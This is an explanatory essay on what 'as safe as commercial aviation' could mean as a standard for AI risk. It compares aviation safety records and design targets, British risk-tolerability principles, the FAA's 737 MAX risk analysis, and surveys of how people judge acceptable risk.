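# Commercial Aviation as a Yardstick for Acceptable AI Risk

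## What does it mean to call a risk acceptable?

People often use a familiar industry, usually commercial aviation, as the standard for how safe artificial intelligence (AI) should be. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) of the University of Queensland reported that 94% of 933 surveyed Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. This standard is easy to agree with, but it is hard to say what it requires. Airline passengers run a risk each time they fly, and AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. The standard could also refer to either the failure rate set in advance for aircraft designers or the death rate measured afterwards, which are different figures. Somebody would also have to decide what happens to an AI system that falls short.

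### Likelihood, severity and expected deaths

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988, after a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear reactor, and revised it in 1992. It defines risk as the chance of something bad happening combined with the consequences if it does. In everyday speech, people often mean only one of the two. Someone who watches a steeplechaser approach a high fence and says "that's risky" usually means that a fall would be nasty, regardless of how likely it is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) applies the same definition to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the time.

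Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The British regulator put the yearly chance of an air crash in Britain killing 500 people at about 1 in 1,000, or half an expected death a year. Electricity in the home was then killing about 40 people a year, about 80 times as many. This measure is useful for comparing different kinds of risk, but it omits how many people die at once. Half a death a year could mean one person dying every two years or 500 dying together once every thousand years, and a country would prepare for those very differently. The Health and Safety Executive therefore held that risk "can never be reduced to a single quantity".

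### Acceptable, tolerable, targeted, recorded

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes acceptable risks from tolerable ones. An acceptable risk is one that those who bear it, or those who decide for them, are willing to take more or less as it stands in return for its benefits. A tolerable risk is one that people put up with for its benefits, provided somebody keeps it under control and reduces it where practicable. The HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that handle dangerous chemicals, divides risks into three regions. Those at the top are unacceptable, and those at the bottom are broadly acceptable. Those in between are tolerable only if the operator has made them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which in British law means paying for each further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The HSE suggested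 an upper limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year for a member of the public living with a large industrial hazard.

People in aviation use the words more loosely. Kristy Kiernan of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University told reporters that "one fatality is unacceptable to us", according to AviationPros' *How safe is air travel really*. Taken literally, that standard would ground every airline. In the regulator's vocabulary, the risk she described is tolerable, because airlines keep flying while trying to reduce it.

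"As safe as aviation" could refer to aviation's safety target or its safety record. A safety target is the failure or accident rate that a design or system has to stay below, while a safety record is the accident or death rate observed in use. Koessler and colleagues report that American aviation guidance sets a target of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The record covers deaths from every cause, including collisions and human error, so it cannot be inferred from that target.

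### The unit of exposure

The safety record itself can be measured in several ways. In 2023, 40,901 people died on American highways and 327 in the air, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Transportation Statistics Annual Report 2025* (2025). Historically, nine in ten of the air deaths have come from general aviation, which is mostly private flying. The raw counts are a poor measure of how dangerous either activity is, because Americans travel far more by road than by air. A usable rate counts the risk per unit of exposure, such as a flight, an hour, a kilometre, a person or a year.

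A study that Embry-Riddle published in May 2026 is a good worked example. It covers American airlines from 2016 to 2025, though some of its data sets end a year or two earlier. The centre that produced it receives money from Boeing, but the university says Boeing took no part in the study. AviationPros gives the study's rates as 1.1 deaths per 100 billion miles by airline and 6.9 per billion miles in cars, vans and pickup trucks. AvGeekery's *Embry-Riddle Aviation Safety Study Puts Viral Flying Fears Into Perspective* adds a rate of about one death per 97 million boardings.

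Converting the car rate also requires the length and speed of an average drive. eDriving, a driver-safety company, reports national totals from a 2022 survey by the research foundation of the AAA, the American motoring association: 227 billion driving trips, 93 billion hours and 2.8 trillion miles. The average trip is therefore about 12 miles, at about 30 miles an hour. For aircraft, the table uses an assumed average speed of 400 miles an hour from gate to gate.

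| Unit of exposure | Deaths, flying | Deaths, driving | Driving compared with flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per billion kilometres | 0.007 | 4.3 | about 630 times riskier |
| Per billion hours | about 4 | about 210 | about 47 times riskier |
| Per billion trips | about 10 | about 85 | about 8 times riskier |

The aircraft and cars are the same in every row. Flying's advantage shrinks from 630 per mile to 8 per trip because an average boarding covers about 940 miles, about 76 times as far as an average drive, so counting by distance spreads each airline death over many more units. The hourly figure is the least certain of the three. At a flying speed of 500 miles an hour the ratio would be 38, and Turbli's *The safest transport modes ranked by statistics from 10 years of data* gives 130, using different American data. Counting by the year widens the gap again. AvGeekery reports that an American's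 yearly risk of dying in a car accident is more than 5,800 times the risk of dying in an airline accident, because the yearly figure also reflects how much more people drive.

In this example flying is safer by every measure, but that has not always been the case. Figures that a British minister gave Parliament, recorded in Hansard (2002), put car deaths at 4 per 100 million passenger journeys in each of the years 1998, 1999 and 2000, and air deaths at 0, 6 and 4. The risk per journey was nearly the same, even though flying was already much safer for a given distance.

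The right unit of risk depends on the question. Someone choosing between driving and flying the same 900 miles should compare the risk per mile, which is far lower for flying. Someone about to board a plane who wonders about that flight wants the risk per boarding. Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University makes the same point and reserves yearly and lifetime figures for public health comparisons.

Average death rates can also mislead when comparing flying with driving. In *Is it safer to fly or drive?*, Evans, Frick and Schwing objected to the usual comparison of passenger deaths per passenger mile in the air with all deaths per vehicle mile on the road. They added that the drives that compete with flights are mostly on rural interstate highways, which are not average roads, and that risk varies widely between drivers. The Embry-Riddle rates correct the mismatch between passenger miles and vehicle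 miles, but they still average over every road and driver, so a sober driver on a motorway gives up less safety by not flying than the table suggests.

Estimates of aviation risk are also fragile because fatal crashes are rare. A ministerial answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament lists British air deaths per billion passenger kilometres as 0.0, after rounding, for every year from 2011 to 2021. Flying still carried some risk, but these figures are too coarse to calculate a ratio of car risk to air risk. Researchers therefore pool many years of data, and even then one bad crash can change the result.

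In the Queensland headline, Noetel compares a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight with forecasters' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The flight figure is the risk to one passenger on one journey, while the AI estimates cover a whole population over most of a century. Any ratio between them depends on how one converts the units, and that choice can matter as much as the underlying estimates.

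### Three uses of a familiar industry

A writer can compare a risk to aviation to convey how large it is, to argue that people should accept or refuse it, or to set a limit that somebody must meet. These uses are easy to confuse, but each needs different support.

A comparison meant only to convey the size of a risk has the fewest requirements. It needs sound figures, matching units and matching outcomes. The Health and Safety Executive, for example, told readers that a pound of sugar holds about a million grains, so a one-in-a-million chance is the chance of picking out one particular grain. Matching outcomes can be hard. The regulator noted that someone killed by a radiation-induced cancer typically loses about 15 years of life, against about 35 for someone killed in an accident. It suggested counting such a cancer death as roughly 0.43 of an accidental death if lost years are what matters.

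Comparing the sizes of two risks is not enough to show that either is acceptable or unacceptable. Streetsblog California's opinion piece *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) contrasts the near-absence of airline passenger deaths with about 40,000 road deaths a year, and blames the difference on what leaders decide is "safe enough". The numbers convey the size of the difference, but to conclude that road deaths on this scale are intolerable, one must also show that flying and driving are alike in the other things people care about, such as what the activity gives them, whether they chose it, and what making it safer would cost. People use the same form of argument in the opposite direction when they say that anyone who flies has no business objecting to a smaller risk from something else.

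The British regulator's own attempt shows how much work an honest comparison takes. Engineers had designed the Thames Barrier, London's flood defence, to keep the yearly chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000. Experts had put the yearly chance of a large accident at the Canvey Island petrochemical works at about 1 in 5,000 after improvements. From these figures, the regulator inferred that 1 in 1,000 a year was perhaps the most that society would tolerate for a major disaster. It then adjusted for the differences between these risks and nuclear power, which took judgements that death rates can't supply. London has little choice about tides, but a country can decline to build reactors, so people might reasonably ask for a lower risk from nuclear power. A reactor accident could also leave land unusable, and many people dread radiation more than other causes of death.

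A binding target also needs an exact description of the event, a unit, a way to check compliance before the harm occurs, and an authority able to refuse permission. The unit is again hard to choose. In 1988 the regulator proposed a limit of one considerable accident in 10,000 years for a whole programme of modern reactors. By 1992 it had concluded that it could not say how many reactors a future programme might safely contain, and it applied the limit to each plant instead. Twenty plants that each just meet such a limit together carry about twenty times the risk of one. Anyone writing a limit for AI would similarly have to choose whether it covers a single model or all models together. Checking compliance is even harder. Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds, which are stated limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, but they consider present estimates of AI risk too unreliable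 for a company to decide by the threshold alone.

### Who may decide

People choose some of the risks they face, and others mostly let them. By the Health and Safety Executive's figures, five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend carries a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100, a hundred times the limit it suggested for members of the public near an industrial plant. The climber takes the risk for their own pleasure and can stop, while the plant's neighbours may have no choice about the risk and no share in the profit. People demand that the risks others impose on them be very low.

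Unlike the climber, a company that releases an AI system accepts risk on behalf of strangers. Koessler and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer whose release adds 0.01% to the risk that someone malicious acquires a biological weapon. The developer earns the revenue while the public bears most of the risk, so the developer's willingness to go ahead is weak evidence that the risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set the limit.

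The British regulator claimed less authority. Its document ends by leaving it to "Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power with the risks". The two positions can be reconciled if a legislature decides whether an activity is worth having and a regulator turns that decision into limits and inspections. But whoever sets the limits also makes part of the political decision, because a strict enough limit can make an activity too expensive to continue, and a loose one can make the legislature's caution meaningless.

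The size of a risk doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. A dam endangers the people below it and supplies water or power to people much further away, but its expected deaths don't show whether the people in danger are the ones who benefit. Koessler and colleagues list three judgements behind any threshold: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to handle uncertainty in both. The British figures for vaccination illustrate the first two. One death per million vaccinations seems acceptable when the disease is dangerous. If an equally effective vaccine with no such deaths became available at the same price, the old one would no longer be acceptable, although its risk had not changed. The regulator also warned that some of its estimates might overstate the danger by a factor of up to ten. Choosing whether to act on the cautious estimate or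 the more likely one means deciding who should bear the consequences of a mistake.

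## How safe is airline travel, and what do aviation's safety targets require?

Comparing AI's safety with that of flying requires a figure for flying, and published figures differ. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026) counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, on 38.7 million flights in 2025. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, counted 85 accidents, four of them fatal, on about 38 million flights.

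| Count | 2024 | 2025 | Average, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IATA: accidents | 54 | 51 | 44 |
| IATA: accidents per million flights | 1.42 | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| IATA: fatal accidents | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| IATA: deaths on board | 244 | 394 | 198 |
| ICAO: accidents | 95 | 85 | |
| ICAO: accidents per million departures | 2.6 | 2.2 | |
| ICAO: fatal accidents | 10 | 4 | |
| ICAO: deaths | 296 | 387 | |

ICAO and IATA disagree even on whether fatal accidents rose or fell in 2025, at least partly because they count differently. ICAO covers only scheduled flights, while IATA also covers charter and cargo flights. IATA leaves out accidents with minor damage by requiring repair costs above $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's hull reserve value, whichever is lower. It has not raised the $1 million threshold since 2005, so inflation has brought milder accidents into the count and hidden some of the improvement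 in safety. IATA also counts only deaths on board. The Air India crash at Ahmedabad in June 2025 killed 241 people in the aircraft and 19 on the ground, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and ICAO includes all 260.

That one crash accounts for two-thirds of the deaths ICAO counted that year. Annual totals vary widely, from 72 deaths in 2023 to 296 in 2024 (ICAO, 2025). Fatal accident rates pooled over five years are steadier. By IATA's count, airlines had one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Accident rates also differ widely by region. In 2025, African airlines had 7.86 accidents per million flights and North Asian airlines had 0.16.

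Full-year figures for 2026 will not be available until 2027. When IATA published its 2025 figures in March 2026, it warned that the outbreak of war between the US and Israel on one side and Iran on the other, the latest case of military activity near flight corridors, had caused significant disruption. It also reported a sharp rise in interference with satellite navigation, with reports of spoofing (false position signals) 193% higher in 2025 than in 2023.

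### Fifty years of death risk

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT who has followed the risk over a much longer period, asked in *Is It Safe?* (2005) what chance a passenger has of dying on a randomly chosen flight. His measure weights each crash by the share of passengers it kills and ignores the length of the flight, because length has almost no effect on the risk. On domestic jets in rich countries in the 1990s, the chance was 1 in 13 million. Someone who took one such flight every day would fly for about 36,000 years on average before dying in a crash.

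His later series counts deaths per passenger boarding worldwide, and includes deliberate attacks as well as accidents. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* sets out the results:

| Period | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk has roughly halved every decade and is now about 39 times lower than at the start. Barnett divides countries into three groups. In the two safer groups, which include the United States, the European Union, China, India and Brazil, the risk was about 1 in 80 million in 2018–2022. The third group's risk was 36.5 times that of the first, so the level of risk meant by "as safe as flying" also depends on where one flies. Noetel's figure of 1 in 30 million in the Queensland comparison falls between the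 world figure and the figure for the safer countries.

ICAO's 2025 rate of 78 deaths per billion passengers is about 1 death per 13 million passengers, no better than Barnett's figure for 2018–2022. But the ICAO rate covers only one year, and ICAO counts a slightly different set of deaths.

Barnett and his co-author estimated that the spread of Covid-19 on aircraft led to around 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022, far more than died in crashes. In the estimate for the United States before vaccines were widely available, most of those who died had not flown but had caught the virus from someone infected during air travel. The main series excludes Covid-19 deaths, as does the usual safety record, which counts what happens to aircraft and the people in or near them. Anyone who adopts the airline record as a standard for another technology would have to decide whether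 to count harm that spreads in this way.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The one-in-a-billion figure applies to aircraft design. American and European certification rules, both numbered 25.1309, require any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, whatever faults cause it. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing as catastrophic.

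The number itself appears in guidance on how to comply. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), also known as AC 25.1309-1B, traces it to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out the same arithmetic in AMC 25.1309, part of EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*:

1. Past experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
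2. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's own systems. New designs should do no worse, so all system failures together get a limit of one per 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷.
3. Nobody can check that total without analysing every system on the aircraft numerically, which the British authority found impractical. It assumed instead that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions.
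4. Sharing the limit equally among them gives 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹, or one per billion flight hours for each condition.

EASA admits that the hundred was chosen "arbitrarily". Had the British assumed a thousand conditions, the famous number would be one in 10 billion.

The resulting limit applies to one failure condition, averaged over the flight hours of all aircraft of a type, and not to the total risk of a flight, an aircraft or the industry. If the average flight lasts two and a half hours, as in one of the FAA's worked examples, the world's airlines flew about 97 million hours in 2025. A single failure condition exactly at the limit on every aircraft would then cause a catastrophe about once in ten years. A hundred such conditions would cause about ten a year, more than the eight fatal accidents IATA counted from all causes. Airlines therefore have fewer fatal accidents than the original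 limits would allow if every design only just met them.

Assuming an average flight of 2.5 hours, one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights is one per 14 million flight hours, about 70 times as frequent as one per billion. The two rates are for different events, so we can learn little about aviation from the ratio. But anyone who mistook the design figure for the airline accident rate and applied it to another industry would be holding that industry to a standard about 70 times stricter than airlines achieve.

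### How a design passes

Designers reach such low probabilities by ensuring that a catastrophe requires several failures together. The rules forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. One of the FAA's examples combines two faults. The first happens about once in 100,000 hours, so its chance on a two-and-a-half-hour flight is 1 in 40,000. The second happens about once in a million hours but stays hidden until it is checked for. Checking every ten hours keeps the chance that it is present to about 1 in 100,000. The chance of both on one flight is therefore about 1 in 4 billion.

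Multiplying the two is valid only if they are independent. If one fire, one leaking pipe or one maintenance mistake can cause both, the real probability may be thousands of times higher. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for shared causes, including mistakes in the specification or the design. It also treats the calculation as only part of the evidence. A design that meets the limit is still unacceptable if experience shows that the failure can happen. A calculated result up to three times the limit can pass, because the guidance requires only a figure "on the order of" one in a billion. The FAA adds that its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

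Less serious failures have looser limits. The limit for a hazardous condition, which could kill a few people or overwhelm the pilots, is about once in 10 million flight hours. The limit for a major condition, such as one that significantly increases the crew's workload, is about once in 100,000 flight hours.

### What the target leaves out

The second step of the derivation set aside nine-tenths of serious accidents because they did not start with the aircraft's systems. Many of those accidents involve aircraft in good working order. In 2025, a turboprop operated by an airline from the former Soviet states flew into terrain under its pilots' control, killing 48 people. PSA Airlines flight 5342 collided with a military helicopter near Washington, and 64 people on the flight died. Errors by pilots or air traffic controllers can cause such accidents even when every system meets its safety target.

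In the analysis, manufacturers have to consider the mistakes that crews and mechanics could reasonably make. They may also count on a pilot to respond correctly to a failure, as long as the response doesn't need exceptional skill or strength. But the final judgement assumes that the airline follows the approved procedures for operating and maintaining the aircraft, so the target does not cover an airline that ignores them.

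Safety analysis treats weather similarly. For example, the FAA lets manufacturers assume a crosswind above 20 knots on 1 flight in 100, and they must show that their systems work in those conditions. This does not cover a captain's decision to land in a storm. EASA excludes sabotage from its analysis, whereas Barnett's data include deaths from attacks.

Regulators have also left some equipment out of their probability targets because they could not work out the probabilities. Evacuations happen in so many ways that the FAA has been unable to define scenarios in which a manufacturer could show that exit and emergency lighting equipment complies. The FAA instead requires particular design features or reliability tests.

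### Learning from accidents

Changes in the target can't explain the long fall in deaths. By the FAA's account, its guidance on using these probabilities has not changed since the 1970s, while the risk per boarding has fallen about 39-fold. The target may still have contributed, as aircraft designed to meet it replaced older ones. Barnett's paper measures the trend rather than its causes. He suggests that collision avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, all played a part, but he does not say how much each contributed.

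Accident investigations inform design through extensive record-keeping. *Aviation Safety Oversight Tools, Technologies, and Techniques* (Gilbert, Lamont and Bell, 2025) describes how NTSB investigators assign each cause a standard code, so that every accident involving a drunk pilot carries the same one. Analysts can then count how often a hazard has caused accidents and how bad they were. A search may miss hazards filed under other names, so the FAA has developed a system that translates between vocabularies. The system also covers reports of incidents that didn't become accidents, including those sent to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. IATA keeps a worldwide database of anonymized incident reports. Incident reports matter more as crashes become rarer, because a handful of fatal accidents a year can't reveal every weakness.

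The learning is patchy, however. Countries completed only 63% of the accident reports that international rules required for 2019–2023, according to IATA. The share was 78% in North America and 19% in Africa, the region with the highest accident rate. National regulators averaged 69% in ICAO audits in 2025, and were particularly weak at resolving known safety problems and keeping enough qualified staff. Airlines that have passed IATA's own safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights, against 2.55 for the rest. This may be partly because safer airlines are more likely to seek the audit.

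### When a flaw appears in service

When regulators find that an aircraft is more dangerous than its designers calculated, they may let it keep flying, even with a fault that would have kept it from being certified. The FAA has a separate method for assessing these cases, described in a draft revision of its *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*. Engineers estimate how often the fault will occur, how likely it is to cause an accident, and what share of the people on board would die. They then calculate the expected deaths over the fleet's remaining life if nobody orders a fix. They calculate the risk during the repair period separately and compare it with a guideline for that period. Managers use this comparison to determine how many days they have before the fleet's accumulated risk reaches the limit.

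The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case. The FAA certified it in March 2017 as the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967 (House Transportation Committee, 2020). On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Suspicion fell on MCAS, software Boeing had added to counteract the aircraft's tendency to pitch its nose up. The FAA issued a directive warning pilots about the system.

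Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) reports that FAA staff completed a risk analysis of the 737 MAX on 3 December. They projected 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years if nobody made improvements, assuming a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer. He meant this as criticism of the MAX, but it also implies that some other aircraft had been projected to have several fatal accidents.

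If all 4,800 aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 45 years, the fleet would fly about 650 million hours. A failure condition at the one-in-a-billion design limit would then cause less than one accident, so the FAA had projected a risk roughly 24 times the limit. PBS's *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix* (2019) notes that the FAA did not ground the aircraft until a second one crashed, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

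In the FAA's defence, the forecast of 15.4 assumed that the fleet would never be fixed, and Boeing was working on a fix. The agency said it used the analysis to validate its directive to pilots, and Good Morning America reports that the analysis was meant to set a timeline for the fix. Stephen Dickson, who by then led the FAA, conceded to Congress that the analysis showed an unacceptable level of risk, so the disagreement was about how long to tolerate that risk.

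The estimate was probably too low. If the 15.4 accidents were spread evenly over the fleet and the years, 400 aircraft (an illustrative number for the early fleet) would have had about a 1 in 130 chance of a fatal crash in the 14 weeks between the analysis and the second accident. A faulty assumption is a more likely explanation for the crash than bad luck. The FAA had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow its directive and react correctly within ten seconds, according to AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). If only 90 in 100 could, the share of failures that ended in a crash would be ten times higher.

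Congress later ordered a review by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering. The FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the reviewers, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The National Academies learned that the agency had only one recognised expert in its method for assessing such risks. They recommended that it appoint several and update the accident rates in its handbook.

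### Who checks, and how much risk they want

The MAX crashes also drew attention to delegated certification. The FAA authorises other people, many of them the manufacturer's employees, to make some findings about a new design on its behalf. This gives the agency access to engineers who know the aircraft well, but their employer wants the aircraft approved. A Senate committee concluded that the FAA's oversight of certification "has eroded" and that the process put too much pressure on line engineers and production staff, according to FLYING Magazine's *Senate Committee's 737 Max Report Critical of FAA, Boeing*.

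Others thought the system was basically sound. A five-person expert committee found certification effective, although it called some of the underlying assumptions outdated and wanted manufacturers to adopt formal safety management systems. FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* quotes Sam Graves, the senior Republican on DeFazio's committee, as saying the findings dispelled the idea that certification was broken and needed rebuilding. Congress still passed a law in December 2020 intended to strengthen the FAA's direct oversight. In line with that law, the agency's 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and the time pilots need to respond to them.

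In 2026 the FAA also faced some pressure to accept more risk. *Departing FAA Leader Says Agency Is Being 'Nudged' to Embrace Risk* (Daleo, 2026) reports a speech to the drone industry by Chris Rocheleau, the agency's outgoing deputy administrator, about integrating drones into American airspace. A rule on flying drones beyond the operator's sight had stalled, with drone companies asking for leniency and pilots worried about safety. Nobody had proposed a looser standard for airliners, but they may still be affected, since ICAO expects collision risk to need more attention as drones join increasingly busy airspace.

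Even specialists have never settled on one measure of air safety. Barnett, in *Measure for Measure*, found The Wall Street Journal using fatal accidents per million departures in one article and fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in others, while Boeing had long counted aircraft damaged beyond repair. A person who asks for AI to be "as safe as aviation" could have any of these numbers in mind:

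| Possible meaning | Figure | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents of any severity, 2025 (IATA) | 1.32 | per million flights |
| Accidents of any severity, 2025 (ICAO) | 2.2 | per million departures |
| Fatal accidents, 2021–2025 (IATA) | 1 | per 5.6 million flights |
| Deaths, 2025 (ICAO) | 78 | per billion passengers |
| A passenger's risk of death worldwide, 2018–2022 (Barnett) | 1 | per 13.7 million boardings |
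| A passenger's risk in the two safer groups of countries, 2018–2022 (Barnett) | 1 | per 80 million boardings |
| Design limit for all catastrophic system failures together | 1 | per 10 million flight hours |
| Design limit for one catastrophic failure condition | 1 | per billion flight hours |
| Projected risk of the 737 MAX without a fix (FAA) | 15.4 fatal accidents | per 4,800 aircraft over about 45 years |
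| The industry's stated goal (IATA and ICAO) | 0 deaths | none needed |

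## Why do people accept some risks and refuse others that are no larger?

Americans put up with about 40,000 road deaths a year, but regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. Something besides the size of a risk must affect how people respond to it. Researchers study which risks people accept either by inferring it from what they do (revealed preference) or by asking them (expressed preference). The difference matters for anyone using aviation as a standard, because the airline safety record might not reflect what the public wants.

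### Inferring preferences from death rates

In a 1969 article in *Science*, Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the best-known attempt to infer preferences from behaviour. He assumed that a society that has long lived with a technology has roughly balanced its benefits against its dangers. For each activity, he used national accident records to estimate the risk of death, and he estimated the benefit in dollars per person. He plotted risk against benefit, with separate curves for voluntary and involuntary activities.

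*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) lists three results that Starr drew from these plots. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk seemed to rise with the third power of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous. The risk of dying from disease also seemed to serve as a yardstick. As driving became safer, more people took it up, until nearly everyone took part and the risk levelled off slightly below that of disease. Starr attached caveats, but other writers often quoted the results as laws of behaviour.

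Otway and Cohen repeated the analysis with Starr's own data and got different answers. Part of the third-power rule came from miners' wages, which rose with accident rates. But miners would earn a wage even if the work were safe. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as basic pay, the remaining pay rose roughly linearly with the danger. For voluntary activities in general, the best fit was a power of 1.8. For involuntary ones it was about six, but that curve was fitted to only three points: driving, commercial aviation and electric power. Starr had also plotted natural hazards, but assigned them no benefit.

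The two refitted curves cross, so the gap between voluntary and involuntary risks depends on the level of benefit and disappears where the curves meet. Otway and Cohen considered any fixed ratio between the two kinds of risk speculative. Starr's estimates of benefit also depended heavily on his method. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per American by estimating how much national output would fall without it, but using the utility industry's output would have given only about $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of benefit, a tenfold change in benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of a thousand, which is as large as the gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risks.

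A more basic objection is that people may not approve of the risks they live with, and better data would not remove it. A miner may take a dangerous job because the town has no other, and a commuter may drive because there is no train. Otway and Cohen pointed out that incomes had risen along with car travel, so people may have driven more because they could afford cars. Accident records show actual risks, but people act on the risks they perceive, often with poor information. Starr counted about four deaths a year for each conventional power station of a million kilowatts, and used that figure to judge nuclear power. This makes sense only if the public had accepted those deaths, and most people probably didn't know about them.

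### Asking people directly

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues surveyed 76 people, all members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon or their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, skiing, commercial aviation and nuclear power. Some participants rated each item's total benefit to society and others rated its risk of death. Both groups gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item with a risk score of 20 was judged twice as risky as the lowest.

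All the participants then judged whether each risk was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. The researchers defined an acceptable risk as one where extra safety would not be worth its cost. Participants judged that the activity should be safer in about half of cases, that its risk was acceptable in 40%, and that it could be riskier in 10%. This is strong evidence against assuming that people approve of existing risks, at least for this group, which the researchers described as generally liberal and environmentally minded.

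The risks that participants said they would accept rose with benefits, which gives Starr some support, though current risks had little systematic relationship with benefits. The correlations between acceptable risk and benefit were weak, at 0.42 for participants who had rated risks and 0.31 for those who had rated benefits, so benefit accounted for at most 18% of the variation.

Participants also rated each risk on nine characteristics, such as how voluntary, new or controllable it was. Many of these ratings were correlated, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method, to reduce them to two underlying dimensions. The first, dread, was high for risks that are fatal, kill many people at once and provoke a gut reaction. The second, unfamiliarity, was high for risks that are new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. Together they accounted for about 80% of the variation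 in the ratings. Commercial aviation scored especially high on dread, and nuclear power on both dimensions.

The researchers asked students, members of a business and service club, and experts the same questions. *Rating the Risks* reports that the experts' judgements of risk closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year, and were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics. The public's judgements followed annual deaths only moderately, and depended much more on dread and on how many people might die in a disastrous year. Almost 40% of respondents thought nuclear power would kill more than 10,000 people in such a year. An official study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the chance of it happening was about 1 in 2 million a year.

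The disagreement was partly about facts and partly about what counts as risk. An expert who counts average deaths and a neighbour who worries about the worst year can rate the same reactor differently without either miscalculating.

### Airlines could be riskier

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 survey online in August 2013 with 75 Americans. People ranked the 30 risks in much the same order as before, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two surveys. Dread and unfamiliarity again explained most of the variation in the ratings. But participants now judged that an activity should be safer in only 26% of cases, and that its risk was acceptable in 66%.

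| Rating in 2013 | Airlines | Private flying | Motor vehicles | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to society (scale starts at 10) | 51 | 41 | 60 | 58 |
| Risk of death (scale starts at 10) | 34 | 37 | 50 | 64 |
| Change needed to reach an acceptable risk | could be 1.2–1.4 times riskier | 2.2–2.5 times safer | 4.7–7.9 times safer | 2.5–2.7 times safer |
| Involuntary (1–7) | 2.9 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
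| Personal control (1 = none, 7 = full) | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Kills many people at once (1–7) | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Dread (1–7) | 4.5 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 5.3 |

Respondents gave airlines the highest score of all 30 items for killing many people at once, and the second lowest for personal control. Airlines also ranked second on the overall dread factor, although they had moved closer to the other items since 1978. Yet respondents said flying could be somewhat riskier, only a month after an Asiana Airlines flight crashed in San Francisco. They would have wanted much safer airlines if dread determined what people will accept.

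Dread predicts how risky something seems much better than it predicts how much risk people will accept. In the 2013 data, dread and unfamiliarity together explained about 60% of the variation in perceived risk but only 21% of the variation in acceptable risk.

The ratings for private flying also fit badly with Starr's method. American researchers have put its fatal crash rate per hour flown at 82 times that of the major airlines. By Starr's reasoning, this would show that people accept far more risk when they choose to fly small aircraft. But respondents rated private flying as only slightly riskier than airlines and still wanted it to be more than twice as safe. Starr also classed driving and commercial aviation as involuntary, while these respondents put both on the voluntary side of the scale.

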